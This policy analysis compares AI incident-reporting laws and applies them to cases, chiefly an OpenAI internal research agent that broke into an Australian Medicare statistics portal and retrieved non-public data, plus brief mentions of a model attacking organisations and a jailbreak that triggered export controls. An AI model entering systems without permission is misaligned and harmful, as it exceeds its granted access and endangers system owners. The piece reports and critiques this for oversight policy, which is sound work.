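The table assesses four of these laws against the six questions an outsider can ask about any fix. Its AI Act entries cover only general-purpose models.

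| Question | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the finder report the flaw? | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| What did the company decide? | Severity and impact | Causes and harm | Why the event counts as an incident | Why the event counts as an incident |
| What did it change? | Details of the fix, and publicly from December 2027 | Its response to the incident | Not required | Not required |
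| How did it test the change? | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Whom did it tell? | National team, ENISA and affected users | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | A state office |
| What follows if it does not keep a promise? | Fines for breaking the Act, not a promise | Fines for breaking the Act, not a promise | Penalties that also cover its published safety framework | Penalties for breaking the law |

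None of the four laws requires a company to report how it tested a particular repair. Audits in Illinois could help, but only if the auditors test some repairs themselves. An auditor who merely confirmed that the email company had a testing procedure would have missed that it tested the same message 20 times.

The laws also do little about a vulnerability that has harmed nobody. When the researcher reported the email flaw in March, she had attacked only her own account, so there was no malicious actor and no injury. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that only ethical hackers have exploited, or that the manufacturer patches before an attack. The other three laws wouldn't have required a report either. From December 2027, if the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant, the company would have to publish the flaw "once a security update has been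 made available". It is unclear whether changing a filter on the company's own server counts as making an update available.

The company's reporting duties change if the assistant sends a customer's payroll file to a stranger. If an attacker caused the leak and the product is in scope, the 24-hour deadline applies. A payroll file also contains personal data, so the EU's general data protection law would normally require the company to notify a regulator within 72 hours, and to tell the people whose data leaked if the risk to them was high. This older law is probably the most useful one for many hosted AI products, but only when personal data is involved.

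### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI had an internal agent researching medical spending. The agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally, after reviewing past runs.
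- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- 11 September: the agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: they confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: the responsible minister's team tells the prime minister's office.

OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 days before it sent an email reporting it. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and the government rated the impact as low. But the portal stayed open for 88 days after the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

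The table applies each deadline as if OpenAI had become aware of the breach on 12 August.

| Duty | Latest date for a first report | Recipient | Whether it fits the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 13 August | A national team in the EU, and ENISA | No, because OpenAI didn't make the portal |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | New York | Not yet in force, and nobody was injured |
| Code of Practice | 17 August | The EU's AI Office | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
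| SB 53 | 27 August | California | Probably not, because nobody was injured |

Any of these deadlines would have required an earlier report if the duty behind it had covered the breach. California's law applied to OpenAI at the time, but its definition probably excluded the event. The Code fits best, though it is doubtful whether a low-impact breach in Australia by an internal model would count as serious. None of the four duties would have sent the report to Australia, which would have learned of the breach sooner only if an official in Brussels or Sacramento had passed the report on.

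For a case like this, a useful law would require a developer whose model has entered any system without permission to warn the system's owner within a day or two, wherever the owner is. If OpenAI had written on 13 August and Services Australia had responded as quickly as it later did, the portal would have been offline by about 18 August, four weeks earlier than it was.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to learn more before speaking to those affected. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses that concern by staging its reports, so a company needs hardly any facts to give the first warning. OpenAI has since adopted much the same approach. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

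After learning of the breach, the government waited two weeks to tell the public. On 18 September, the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the following week, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He had good reason to complain about OpenAI's delay, but his own government had also been slow to disclose the breach.

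### Whether mandatory reporting does harm

The security argument is that a government database of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* warns that the EU's new platform will hold a constantly updated list of the continent's most dangerous unfixed weaknesses, and calls it "an extraordinary target".

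The risk is real, but the Act limits it. Manufacturers have to report only vulnerabilities that attackers already use, so at least one attacker knows about a flaw by the time it is reported. The early warning needn't contain technical details. A national team can delay forwarding a report if it has a good security reason, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first receives only general information. A flaw is still more dangerous when more attackers know about it, so authorities should collect only the detail they need to warn people. The risk would be a much stronger argument against a duty to report every unexploited flaw, since that would give attackers many weaknesses they didn't know about.

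Another objection is that legal duties discourage candour. If a deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past runs, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company is extending its review back to November 2025. A company that feared penalties might search less, or tell its engineers not to write down what they suspect.

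Lawmakers have tried to make companies less afraid to report incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act states that reporting alone doesn't increase a company's liability, and California keeps reports out of public records. Neither rule protects a company from a lawsuit over the incident itself, so companies still have some incentive not to look for incidents. A law could counter this by requiring developers to keep their agents' logs and search them regularly, so that they couldn't avoid the duty to report by staying unaware of incidents.

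The objection also depends on companies being candid when no law applies, which the record of 2026 does little to support. OpenAI waited 29 days to warn Australia. Google confirmed its model's attacks on real organisations only after a newspaper asked. OpenAI now supports mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". It also has an interest in a predictable rule, since a company that meets a legal deadline is harder to criticise than one that chose its own.

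Confidential reports make it easier for companies to be frank with officials, but the public then has to trust the officials instead of the company. ENISA's report on trends is due only every two years and goes to a group of EU governments. California's yearly summary won't identify developers, so customers can't use it to compare them. Authorities could publish how many reports each company filed, when it filed them and how many flaws remain unfixed, without revealing how any attack works.

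### Evaluators and the White House accord

Some companies have offered to accept more outside scrutiny than any law requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could see decisions as people make them. METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI only after the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator already there on 27 June could have asked why the tests were continuing, and might have noticed in August that nobody had yet written to Australia.

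That is a real advantage, but an evaluator who can only advise the company adds little that outsiders can check. The contract should let evaluators tell a regulator about an incident, and publish their conclusions without the company's approval. It should also bar the company from dismissing them over a critical finding. Even then, evaluators who work with the same engineers for years may come to share their assumptions, so rotating the evaluators would be sensible.

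On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but it could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because a company would then have to explain publicly why it ignored one. If they report only to the boards that hired them, customers will learn little more than that an audit took place.

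### Official investigations and enforcement

Investigators can compel answers that a voluntary reviewer can only request. At least two investigations are under way in the United States. In September, a federal official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026). Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach.

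Australia's case shows that legislators can obtain part of the record of an incident. The detailed Medicare timeline is public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the documents and the minister released almost 100 pages on 23 November. These are government documents, though, and Information Age's timeline has no entry between 12 August and 10 September, when OpenAI knew about the incident but Australia did not. A parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in October, after Altman declined to appear. The committee got an apology and an explanation, but OpenAI's internal messages from the weeks missing from the timeline would be better evidence. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents.

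There is no public sign yet of a fine under any of the reporting duties described here. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty began only in September, and New York's has yet to begin. California's has applied all year, but its reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed late or failed to file.

The toughest official response to a reported flaw so far did not rely on any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the US government used its export-control powers to suspend access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Its stated reason was a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. disclose.io's bulletin *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide, and that the government had published no technical threshold for such an order and offered no visible way to appeal. The July issue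 of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June but warned that they could return. Without a published threshold, a developer that receives a similar report can't tell whether the government will ignore the flaw or take the product off the market, so the developer has a reason to keep the report private.
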